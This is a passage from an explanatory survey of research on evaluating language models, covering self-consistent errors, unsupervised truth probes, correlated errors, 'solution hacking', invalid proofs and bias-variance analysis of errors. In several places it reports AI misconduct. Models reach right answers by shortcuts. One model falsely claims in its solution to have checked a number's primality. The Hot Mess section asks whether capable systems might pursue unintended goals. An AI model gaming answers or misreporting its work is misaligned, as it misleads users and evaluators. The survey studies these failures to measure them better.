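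Other kinds of detector also did worse on self-consistent errors than on the rest. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors and 0.67 to 0.85 on the others. The best detectors were probes, small classifiers that Tan and colleagues trained on labelled examples of the model's internal activity. They scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on the others. So the model's internal activity carries some signal of self-consistent errors, but a weaker one. On the science questions, larger models also made fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

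Ganesh and colleagues tested retrieval, which searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt, on two benchmarks built from Wikipedia. Many questions moved into the stable and correct class. Among the remaining errors, more went from stable to prompt-dependent than the other way, apparently because different wordings of a question brought up different documents. (The researchers generated these rewordings automatically and did not check that each one kept its meaning.) This shift makes the system less consistent, but it also makes some errors easier to catch, because asking again in different words can expose them.

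### The consistency dilemma

Developers often have a model check its own work. A coding agent, for instance, writes a change to a program and then reviews it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured whether models apply a concept the same way when producing work and when checking it. In each of their 12 tests, a model produces something with a stated property and then judges whether it has that property. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then answers it. In another, the model writes a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning and then has to recognise the reasoning as incomplete.

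Mancoridis and Hitzig ran the tests on ten models and 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule, which the models had identified in questions from five benchmarks. Guessing produces agreement half the time on a yes-or-no test but only a fifth of the time with five options, so they corrected the scores for chance:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were consistent 77% of the time on the "none of the above" test. Correcting for the 20% agreement expected by chance gives a score of (0.77 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the models, the highest score was 0.91, on a test in which they listed wrong attributes of a concept and then had to identify them as wrong. The lowest was −0.08, slightly worse than chance, for identifying their own incomplete reasoning.

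The researchers then compared these scores with the share of known medical mistakes that each model repeated for each of 49 medical concepts. They used 215 mistakes that language models had made in conversations with patients, such as treating chest tightness as anxiety in someone with heart disease. Clinicians had confirmed each mistake. The researchers controlled for each model's accuracy on exam questions about the same concept, which averaged 90%.

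More self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. The regression coefficient was 1.116 on the log-odds scale, so moving from chance-level to perfect self-consistency would multiply the odds of repeating a mistake by e^1.116, or about three. A more typical difference of one standard deviation (0.21) would multiply them by about 1.26. Models with higher exam accuracy made fewer mistakes.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than one would expect from 440 pairs of model and concept. Nearly all of it comes from differences between only ten models. (There may be only nine, since one appendix reports dropping Gemini 3 from the medical part, though another gives the number as ten.) Allowing for correlation between results from the same model raises the p-value from below one in a million to 0.036, and even that figure is unreliable with so few models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig gave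 each model its own baseline, the coefficient fell to 0.147, with a p-value of 0.66. So the concepts a given model applied most consistently were not noticeably the ones on which it repeated the most mistakes.

Any other difference between the models could explain the pattern. One possibility is that some models say yes more readily, which can raise agreement on many of the tests. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency. Leaving out the test on incomplete reasoning also lowers the coefficient to 0.617 (p = 0.24). The study is therefore weak evidence that consistency causes mistakes, but the more consistent models in this group were no safer, which is a reason not to choose a medical model for its self-consistency.

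### Looking for truth through consistency

Some researchers have tried to use consistency to find out what a model represents as true, regardless of what it writes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe on a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The activations come from pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For each version, the probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the answer is true.

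Training uses no labels. It looks for a probe that makes this quantity as small as possible, on average over all the pairs:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the probe's output for the "yes" version and p⁻ is its output for the "no" version. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. The second penalises a probe for giving both about 0.5. The method assumes that truth is consistent in this way and that few other features in a model are.

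*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the formula can't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term becomes (h − h)² = 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. An animal detector therefore gets a perfect score, just as a truth detector would. So does a truth detector with its outputs reversed, which is the flip again. The original method checks the probe's accuracy to decide which way round it works, which requires labels.

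The proof shows that such probes exist in principle. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training finds them, using film reviews. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Contrast-consistent search and two similar methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another experiment, each prompt stated that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's stated opinion accurately and the review's actual sentiment poorly. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have tracked only whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than Alice's opinion.

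Later methods have the same weakness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods, including some that learn from an easy labelled task and then move to a harder one. One dataset contained political statements, and the prompt asked either whether a statement was accurate or which way it leaned politically. Most methods picked up the political leaning in both cases, because it was the more prominent feature in the model. Combining several methods only partly helped.

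### When different models agree

A second model could catch the first one's consistent errors if it doesn't make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined hundreds of models on multiple-choice benchmarks and found that they often choose the same wrong answer. The overlap was greater for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the link with accuracy, since two good models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

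*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a stronger version of the pattern in a benchmark of 15 models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false statement:

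joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. If p₁ is 10% and p₂ is 5%, then 0.5% of false statements get past both models when their errors are independent (ρ = 0). If the second model errs only where the first does, 5% get past both, ten times as many, although neither model has become less accurate.

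They measured this for 15 open models, after correcting for some models' greater readiness to answer "yes". On average, two models both accepted 13.3% of false statements, whereas independent errors would produce 9.3%. On three of the benchmarks, 8% to 37% of the statements that a typical pair accepted were false, depending on the dataset. Without an answer key, contradictions could prove only that at least 2% to 11% were false. Choosing models from different families made little difference. In probes trained on the models' activations, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

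Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Meta's Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Much of the difference is probably due to the format, because their free-answer questions allowed many wrong answers, while a true-or-false question has only one and a multiple-choice question has a few. They also counted an overlap only if the second model repeated the error every time.

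A second model can therefore help detect self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues added a second model's activations to their probes, the AUROC on these errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct if they often make the same mistakes, and an evaluator can measure how often they do only on questions with known answers.

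## Right answers from invalid reasoning, and wrong answers from sound reasoning

Programs got right answers from bad reasoning before today's language models existed. *Annotating Derivations* (2016) describes a program for algebra word problems that correctly gave two unknown numbers as 13 and 12, although it had put quantities from the question in the wrong places in its equations. The wrong equations happened to have the same solution as the right ones. A model can also reason correctly to the last step and then report a different answer.

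### Solution hacking

Some right answers come from a shortcut around the very thing a problem was meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call this solution hacking and use three tests to identify it:

1. **Targeted crux.** The shortcut replaces an essential step that the problem is meant to test. Guessing a minor intermediate value doesn't count.
2. **Capability bypass.** The shortcut avoids the ability in question. A solution can differ from the reference solution and still pass, because experts may accept several methods.
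3. **Derivational support.** The reasoning does not establish the answer. It shows only that the answer fits some of the stated conditions.

They found five recurring strategies, plus a residual group that includes dropping a condition and solving the easier problem:

- Numerical search: trying numbers until one fits, where the problem calls for a derivation.
- Enumeration: going through candidates and stopping at the first that fits.
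- Pattern guessing: extending a few cases to a general rule. One model listed the first terms of a sequence and guessed a formula based on the golden ratio.
- Formula guessing: asserting a formula instead of deriving it. A model that was stuck on the shape of a hanging elastic rope remembered that it is a parabola, then added a two-line justification.
- Answer guessing: proposing a plausible answer and checking that nothing contradicts it.

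Their main example of numerical search asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and inferred that the primes must be close to it. It then tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality and multiplied six consecutive primes at a time until it found the right product. The answer was correct, but Ren and colleagues count the solution as a hack because the search replaced the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

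The same technique can be legitimate in one problem and a shortcut in another. Suppose a problem asks for every whole number n from 1 to 9 for which n² = 2ⁿ. Trying all nine values gives 2 and 4 and proves there are no others. If the problem instead asks for every positive whole number n, the same nine trials still give the complete answer, but they don't prove it is complete, because they don't test any number above 9.

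Ren and colleagues give two examples from chemistry. In one, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, checked that the percentage matched, and stopped without calculating the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). In the other, the model derived an equation from the data, tried iron, checked every condition, and used the equation to rule out the alternatives.

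### How common the shortcuts are

The main part of the study covers 3,528 solutions by 11 models to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from competitions and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The models were prompted to reason step by step, with no mention of shortcuts. Three judge models (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2) voted on whether each solution was hacked, without seeing the answer key. No model judged its own work, so when one of the three had written the solution, the other two had to agree before it counted as hacked.

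To check this detector, 21 experts labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution. The comparison covers 293 of them. The experts classed 103 as hacked, and the detector caught 63 of those, a recall of 61%. It also flagged 32 of the 190 solutions that the experts considered clean.

The detector missed 40 hacks, more than the number of solutions it wrongly flagged, so Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds. That is too strong, because at the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacked. But they also made a separate estimate, using an earlier detector and correcting for how they had chosen the 300 solutions, and it raised the rates for the three judge models in every subject (from about 13% to 22% in physics). The detector therefore probably undercounts hacks for at least those models.

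Hacking occurred in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Part of this rise comes from the choice of models, because only strong ones were tested on the easy problems. With just the strongest current model from each family, the rate still rose steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% and 26.3%.

These rates include hacked solutions that ended in wrong answers. Accuracy is inflated only by the ones that ended in right answers, so Ren and colleagues also report derivation-adjusted accuracy, or DAA. Let C be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let H be 1 if the solution is hacked and 0 if it isn't. Then

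DAA = average of C × (1 − H) = accuracy × (1 − h),

where h is the share of right answers that were hacked. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 48.1%, and 21.0% of its right answers were hacked, so its DAA was 0.481 × 0.79, or 38.0%. Across the 11 models, h ranged from 8.2% to 44.1%. The table gives six of them.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of right answers hacked | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
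| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 drops from first place on accuracy to third on DAA. Gemini has the lowest share, 8.2%, which may be partly due to the voting rule. Flagging a solution by GPT-5.5 or Kimi K3 required two votes out of three, but flagging one by Gemini required both of the remaining votes.

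To test whether the models could have found the same answers properly, Ren and colleagues gave the three judge models instructions that discouraged shortcuts and let them decline any problem they couldn't solve rigorously. The strictest version required the model to state its planned derivation in advance and mark each key step as derived or guessed. On a set of competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, this version cut the share of hacked solutions from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and DAA fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. Of the 8.2 points of accuracy lost, 4.8 came from hacked answers and 3.4 from answers the detector had not flagged.

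A milder version, which stated the grading rule but allowed enumeration where it was the intended method, reduced hacking to 12.6% and left DAA at 35.1%. DAA should have risen clearly if the models could have derived most of the hacked answers, but it didn't. It did rise on the competition mathematics problems, from 51.9% to 56.2%, under a version that required the model to show that its answer was the only possible one. The models seem to have used shortcuts partly for convenience on problems they could have solved properly, and mostly because they had no better method on the hardest ones. The same expert labels shaped both the instructions and the detector, so some of the fall in hacking may come from models writing in a way that the detector doesn't flag.

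### When a shortcut should count against a model

The search for the six primes is a valid argument as long as the primality tests and the multiplication are correct. Every whole number above 1 has just one prime factorisation, so any six primes with the right product must be the answer. Ren and colleagues, however, say the solution fails the third test because the model checked only that its candidates had that product. The same reasoning works for finding three consecutive primes that multiply to 7,429. The cube root is about 19.5, the nearby primes are 17, 19 and 23, and 17 × 19 × 23 = 7,429, so no other primes can give that product.

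The search works because consecutive primes all lie close to the root, and it would be useless for a product of six unrelated primes. An evaluator who takes the right answer as a sign of skill at factoring large numbers has therefore overestimated the model. This is arguably a flaw in the problem, since the prompt didn't forbid searching and a mathematician with a computer would probably have done the same.

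The argument for the thallium salt, by contrast, is invalid. A matching percentage doesn't identify a salt until you rule out the alternatives, and the model ruled out none. Such guesses can still be right fairly often. The study's figures imply that Claude Opus 4.7 was right on about 43% of its hacked solutions and 42% of the others, so someone who only wants to know how many similar problems it would get right has no reason to mark down the hacked ones. For GPT-4.1, the implied figures were about 7% and 14%.

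Evaluators have two good reasons to mark down right answers reached by invalid reasoning. They may want to predict results on problems where the model can't find the answer by search or memory, or the user may need the derivation itself, for instance to adapt it or to convince somebody else. A model should also lose credit for misreporting its work, whatever the purpose of the test. One model claimed in its solution to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, although the number equals 23² × 1,867. The detector accepted the claim, and an expert found the error by doing the arithmetic.

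DAA gives zero to a conclusive search, a lucky guess and a false report alike, so it is best read as a measure of how often a model used a method the examiner wanted, not of validity. A check for errors in individual steps can't replace DAA. When Ren and colleagues ran such a check on right answers, it passed 16 of 109 hacked solutions and found errors in 62 of 117 clean ones.

### Right answers without proofs

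A model can also find an answer by sensible means and fail to prove it. Suppose it is asked for the largest constant C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. Setting a = b = 1 shows that C can't be larger than 2. If the model then tries a few more pairs, finds no exception and answers 2, it is right, but it hasn't shown that 2 works for every pair. The missing step is that a + b − 2√(ab) equals (√a − √b)², which is never negative.

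*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models reach right answers through invalid reasoning. Its benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 new problems written by International Mathematical Olympiad medallists. About half ask for a constant in an inequality, and the rest ask which of two expressions is larger. One judge model checks the final answer, and four others check the reasoning for conclusions drawn from a few examples, logical gaps, unjustified approximations and calculation errors. A solution counts towards "overall accuracy" only if it passes all five checks.

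| Model | Answer accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |

The model with the best proofs, o3, had the lowest answer accuracy of these four. Its overall accuracy rose to about 31% when Sheng and colleagues let it write at greater length. The judge found logical gaps, the most common fault, in 85% of solutions on average, and reliance on examples, the next most common, in about 60%.

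A step in a proof can be valid even if the model leaves out the reason it follows from what came before. The prompt asked for rigorous steps, so it is fair to mark down solutions with such gaps, but overall accuracy then measures how complete the written proof is as well as whether its steps are valid. Three of the four step judges matched human labels 91% to 96% of the time, but the one for calculations matched them only 71% of the time.

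These results are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. More recent figures come from other tests. On the engineering problems in *EngTrace* (2025), the five best models lost only about 2% of the points for final answers. An automatic check still flagged arithmetic slips in 0.6% to 14.3% of their correct answers, depending on the model, although it has less to flag when a model shows less arithmetic. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, cites a score of 100% for GPT-5.5 on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which asks only for answers. The same model produced accepted proofs for 18.1% of the problems in *TCSAlgBench* itself. Much of that difference must come from the difficulty of the problems, so it doesn't measure the gap between answering and proving. IneqMath avoids this weakness by grading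 the answer and the steps of the same solution.

### Answers that survive when the explanation breaks

If a right answer rests on the explanation that comes with it, a change to the question that ruins the explanation should usually ruin the answer too. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, tested this on five small models, which they told to answer first and explain afterwards. Their method, called MATCHA, inserts random fragments of text into a question until it is about 20% longer. It then replaces some of the fragments so as to maximise

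L_c − λL_a,

where L_c measures how far the explanation has moved from the original, L_a does the same for the answer, and λ adjusts for their different lengths. A judge model blocks replacements that change what the question means.

One question was about three children with 9, 5 and 2 blue balloons. The insertions added a few stray words and the fragment "amps-bal". DeepSeek-R1-7B still gave the right answer, 16, but its explanation counted "Amps-bal" as a fourth child with 2 balloons. This brought the total to 18, and the explanation then included a note that this didn't match.

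The table shows what happened to the questions that two of the models had answered correctly at first, averaged over three question sets.

| After the insertions | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation both right | 56.1% | 54.1% |
| Answer right, explanation wrong | 13.7% | 3.7% |
| Answer wrong | 30.2% | 42.2% |

The other three models fell between these two in the middle row. A second version of the method leaves the words unchanged and slightly alters the numbers that represent them inside the model. Its highest rate of right answers with wrong explanations was 33.1%, for DeepSeek-R1-7B on common-sense questions.

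The effect is real but modest, and many of the answers changed too, so they were less robust than the paper's title suggests. Choosing the fragments carefully also added little. For Llama-3-8B on school mathematics problems, random insertions alone produced a right answer with a wrong explanation 10.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the full method. The models answered first, so the written explanation couldn't have produced the answer. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that a right answer doesn't mean an explanation the model adds afterwards is right. It is weak evidence about current models that write out their reasoning before they answer. GPT-3.5-turbo, which judged the explanations, was also a weak judge by today's standards.

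### Right steps, wrong answer

Valid steps can still lead to a wrong answer, as they did with the misread fraction. *TRACE* (2026) lists several ways well-structured reasoning goes wrong, such as a false premise, a misread question, outdated knowledge or a slip in the final calculation. It also lists choosing the wrong option after reasoning to the right one, in which case the argument itself is sound.

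Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, found a group of such errors with the Novel Operator Test. An operator is a rule that combines two true-or-false values into one. AND, for example, gives True only if both inputs are True. The test uses four familiar operators, four less familiar ones under invented names (BLIF, TARN, QUEX and DREM), and ZENT, which is the standard "exclusive or" in disguise. "Exclusive or" gives True when exactly one input is True. Comparing ZENT with the same operator under its usual name shows whether an unfamiliar name is enough to confuse a model.

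Each problem defines its operator in a table, assigns values to some variables and asks for the value of a chain, such as (A ZENT B) ZENT C. If A is True and B and C are False, both steps give True. The number of steps, or depth, ranges from one to ten. Of the five models tested, none did significantly worse at depth five on ZENT than on the same operator under its usual name.

Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong at depth seven. In all 31, every written step was correct and the last one gave True, but the model then answered False. Another run on 300 new problems produced 34 errors, and a program confirmed that they followed the same pattern. Rao and colleagues also gave the 31 traces to models in new conversations and asked what value the last step had produced. Claude answered correctly for all 31, and GPT-4o for 30.

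These errors all go in the same direction, with the model saying False when it should have said True, but whether they appear on a particular problem is much less predictable. When Rao and colleagues repeated the 31 problems at temperature zero, only 46% of them went wrong in the same way. This fits poorly with their description of the fault as structural rather than random, since whether it occurs on a given problem seems partly random.

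Rao and colleagues contrast these "content failures" (a term unrelated to content effects) with "strategy failures", in which a model tries to answer without working through the steps. On TARN chains of only two steps, GPT-4o usually wrote only a few tokens (short pieces of text) and was right 36% of the time. With three steps, it wrote out its reasoning and reached 98%. The standard prompt told models to answer with only "True" or "False", which probably encouraged the short answers. When a different prompt asked GPT-4o to show its reasoning, its accuracy on two-step TARN chains rose from 33% to 100%.

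Both kinds of failure responded to a prompt that makes the model look up every step in the table and write down the result:

- For the strategy failures, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on two-step chains by 62 percentage points for TARN and 26 for DREM.
- For the content failures, it raised Claude's accuracy at depth seven by 8 to 30 points on the four operators affected. Errors fell from 34 in 300 problems to none.

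The second improvement is more puzzling. Claude's steps were already correct, so better lookups can't be the reason. The layout might explain it, since the prompt ends with a separate line for the final answer. The experiment didn't test the parts of the prompt separately, so it is unclear which one helped.

The finding is well documented but narrow, since GPT-4o made no errors at depth seven and Claude's accuracy recovered at depth eight. Similar errors also appeared when Rao and colleagues mixed several operators in one chain, where 17 of Claude's 19 errors came after correct steps. An accuracy score would count these errors as failures of logic even though the logic was correct.

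### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists would describe the gap in these cases as one between performance, which is what someone does on a test, and competence, which is the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. A lucky guesser performs better than their competence would suggest, and a capable student with a fever performs worse. *Comprehension Without Competence* uses "competence" differently. It describes models that state correct principles but don't reliably apply them, and it reserves "competence" for applying them. In the cognitive scientists' sense, such a model may have the competence but fail in performance.

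Researchers have looked for this gap with ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. In *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a model attempted 160 of these puzzles three times each. A judge model, which saw only the reasoning trace, rated how well the solver had understood the concept. In 38% of the 480 attempts, the rating didn't match the result, either because the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, or because the answer was wrong but the understanding was sound.

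The 38% combines both directions, so it doesn't show whether accuracy made the model look better or worse than it was. It also includes the judge's mistakes. If the judge misrated one trace in five at random, the true rate would be 30%, because 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.38. If it misrated 38%, the true rate could be zero. Hiding the answer keeps it from swaying the judge, but the quality of the trace still limits how good the rating can be.

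In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to solve 480 ConceptARC puzzles and to state the rule behind each transformation. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples but missed that idea, and those that were wrong. In a separate check on 192 rules, pairs of labellers agreed 85% of the time.

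In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the values that occurred least often, sorted them by number and took the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but it relied on the arbitrary numbers that stood for colours in the text version of the puzzle. Renumbering the colours could break Claude's rule without affecting the intended one.

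With puzzles in text form, about 27% of the right answers from OpenAI's o3 came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. When the models saw the puzzles as images, the gap reversed:

| Model, with images | Right answers | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

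Accuracy therefore overstated the models' competence with text and understated it with images. Part of the problem with images was that the models often got the size of the grid wrong. Letting o3 run Python code, which it used partly to analyse the images, raised its accuracy from 5.6% to 29.2%.

The comparison with people is less certain. People saw only the images, and they might also have used number tricks if they had seen text. About 19% of the rules they gave for right answers could not be classified. The models' rules also varied. When Beger and colleagues repeated 48 of the puzzles, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only a little over half of the cases. A further objection is that "intended" means intended by the puzzles' designers. Beger and colleagues accept that a rule that fits every example isn't a logical error. They count unintended rules against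 the models because ARC, the benchmark that ConceptARC imitates, is supposed to measure humanlike abstraction, and people have cited high scores on it as evidence of that.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a benchmark borrowed from human exams is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. An examiner can test a student with three well-chosen questions because at least one of them would reveal any common misunderstanding. A model that sorts colours by number has a misunderstanding the examiner didn't anticipate, so the same questions may not reveal it.

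More test cases for each rule make such accidents less likely. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, compared with three in the original ConceptARC. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the individual grids, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If Qwen3.5-27B had solved either all or none of the grids in each puzzle, it would have solved all ten on 63.5% of the puzzles. If its successes had been scattered at random, the figure would have been about 1%. Requiring all ten grids to be correct helps identify rules that work only some of the time, but it also penalises slips. A model that knew every rule but made random mistakes on 13% of the grids would get all ten right on only about a quarter of the puzzles.

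## Splitting error into bias and variance

A model that gets one test grid in ten wrong may have made a random error, or it may be following a rule that fails on that grid. Asking the same question again helps distinguish the two. With enough attempts at each question, an evaluator can measure how much of the total error is systematic (bias) and how much is random (variance).

### The squared-error formula

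Take a multiple-choice question with four options, of which the first is correct. Write each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The correct answer y is then (1, 0, 0, 0), and an attempt f that picks the second option is (0, 1, 0, 0). The error of an attempt is the squared distance ‖y − f‖²: subtract the lists number by number, square the differences and add them up. A right answer has an error of 0, and a wrong one has an error of 1 + 1 = 2. (This is the Brier score again, extended to several options.)

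Let m be the average of all the attempts. The difference between the correct answer and any one attempt is

y − f = (y − m) + (m − f).

Squaring the right-hand side gives ‖y − m‖² + ‖m − f‖² + 2(y − m)·(m − f). The last term disappears when we average over the attempts, because y − m is the same every time and the differences m − f average to zero. What remains is

average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − m‖² + average of ‖m − f‖²,

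or error = bias² + variance. Bias² measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how widely the attempts scatter around that average.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use the term error-incoherence for the share of the error that is variance. For a set of questions,

error-incoherence = sum of the variances / sum of the errors.

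Suppose two models are both 90% accurate. Model A answers every question wrong on a random tenth of its attempts, and its wrong answers to a given question are always the same. Model B gets the same tenth of the questions wrong on every attempt, giving the same wrong answer each time, and always gets the rest right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bias² | 0.02 | 0.20 |
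| Variance | 0.18 | 0 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.9 | 0 |

Model A's average answer to a question is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), so its bias² is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The squared distance from that average is 0.02 for a right attempt and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 for a wrong one, so the variance is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18. Model B never changes its answer, so its variance is 0. Its bias² is 2 on a tenth of the questions and 0 on the others, which averages 0.20.

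When Model A is wrong, it always picks the same option. The formula still counts most of its error as variance, because nobody can predict which attempts will be wrong. More generally, if a model picks one particular wrong option on a question with probability q and is otherwise right, its error is 2q and its bias² is 2q². Its error-incoherence on that question is therefore 1 − q, which rises as errors become rarer.

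### The logarithmic formula

Some evaluators have a model assign a probability to each option and measure its error as −log of the probability it assigned to the correct one. This error is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

The average answer m is now a geometric mean. For each option, multiply the probabilities from all K attempts and take the K-th root, then divide the results by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1. The error again splits in two:

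average of −log f(correct) = D(y‖m) + average of D(m‖f).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term replaces bias² and equals −log m(correct). The second term is the variance and equals −log Z.

For example, suppose two attempts at a two-option question give the correct option probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Both options have a geometric mean of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, so Z is 0.8 and m is (0.5, 0.5). The bias term is −log 0.5 = 0.693 and the variance is −log 0.8 = 0.223. They add up to 0.916, the average of −log 0.8 and −log 0.2, so the error-incoherence is 0.223 / 0.916 = 0.24.

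A model that only picks an option gives the other options a probability of 0, which has no finite logarithm. Hägele and colleagues therefore add 10⁻¹² to every probability before rescaling.

### Resampling instead of retraining

In statistics textbooks, bias and variance usually describe a training procedure. The statistician trains many models on different samples of data, or with different random seeds, and compares their predictions. Hägele and colleagues keep one trained model fixed. Only the random draws of text change between attempts and, on some benchmarks, the worked examples in the prompt. (The examples bring in the instability that Ganesh and colleagues call prompt multiplicity.)

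Measuring variance by resampling one model, instead of retraining it on different data, changes which errors count as bias. Suppose a model has learned a false date from one unreliable web page in its training data. Retraining on other data would probably remove the error, so the textbook method would count it as variance. Resampling the same model gives the false date every time, so the resampling method counts it as bias. The resampling method is more useful for people who use a model but can't retrain it.

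### The Hot Mess study

Hägele and colleagues did the research in the Anthropic Fellows Program in the summer of 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026. They wanted to know how highly capable AI systems will fail. A system might consistently pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, which would appear as bias, or it might be a "hot mess" whose failures follow no particular goal, which would appear as variance.

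The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all since superseded. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. The tasks were:

- Multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The researchers combined ten sets of worked examples with three attempts each. They also asked the Anthropic and OpenAI models for a probability for each option, so that the models could express uncertainty.
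- Programming tasks from SWE-bench, where an agent has to fix a problem in existing software. Each automatic test of the code counted as one pass-or-fail answer.
- Questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.
- A synthetic task, in which small models learned to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

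Hägele and colleagues' most consistent finding was that error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions. They found this when they grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and on SWE-bench, where error-incoherence rose with the number of actions the agent took.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget, which lets them think for longer, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Length may therefore be partly a symptom of an attempt running into trouble, which could also make its answer less predictable.

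The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easy questions but tended to have higher error-incoherence on the hardest, though this trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at about the same rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions. Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern, but in Meta's Llama 3 family, error-incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest MMLU questions. In the optimiser task, which used models of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell much faster with size than variance did.

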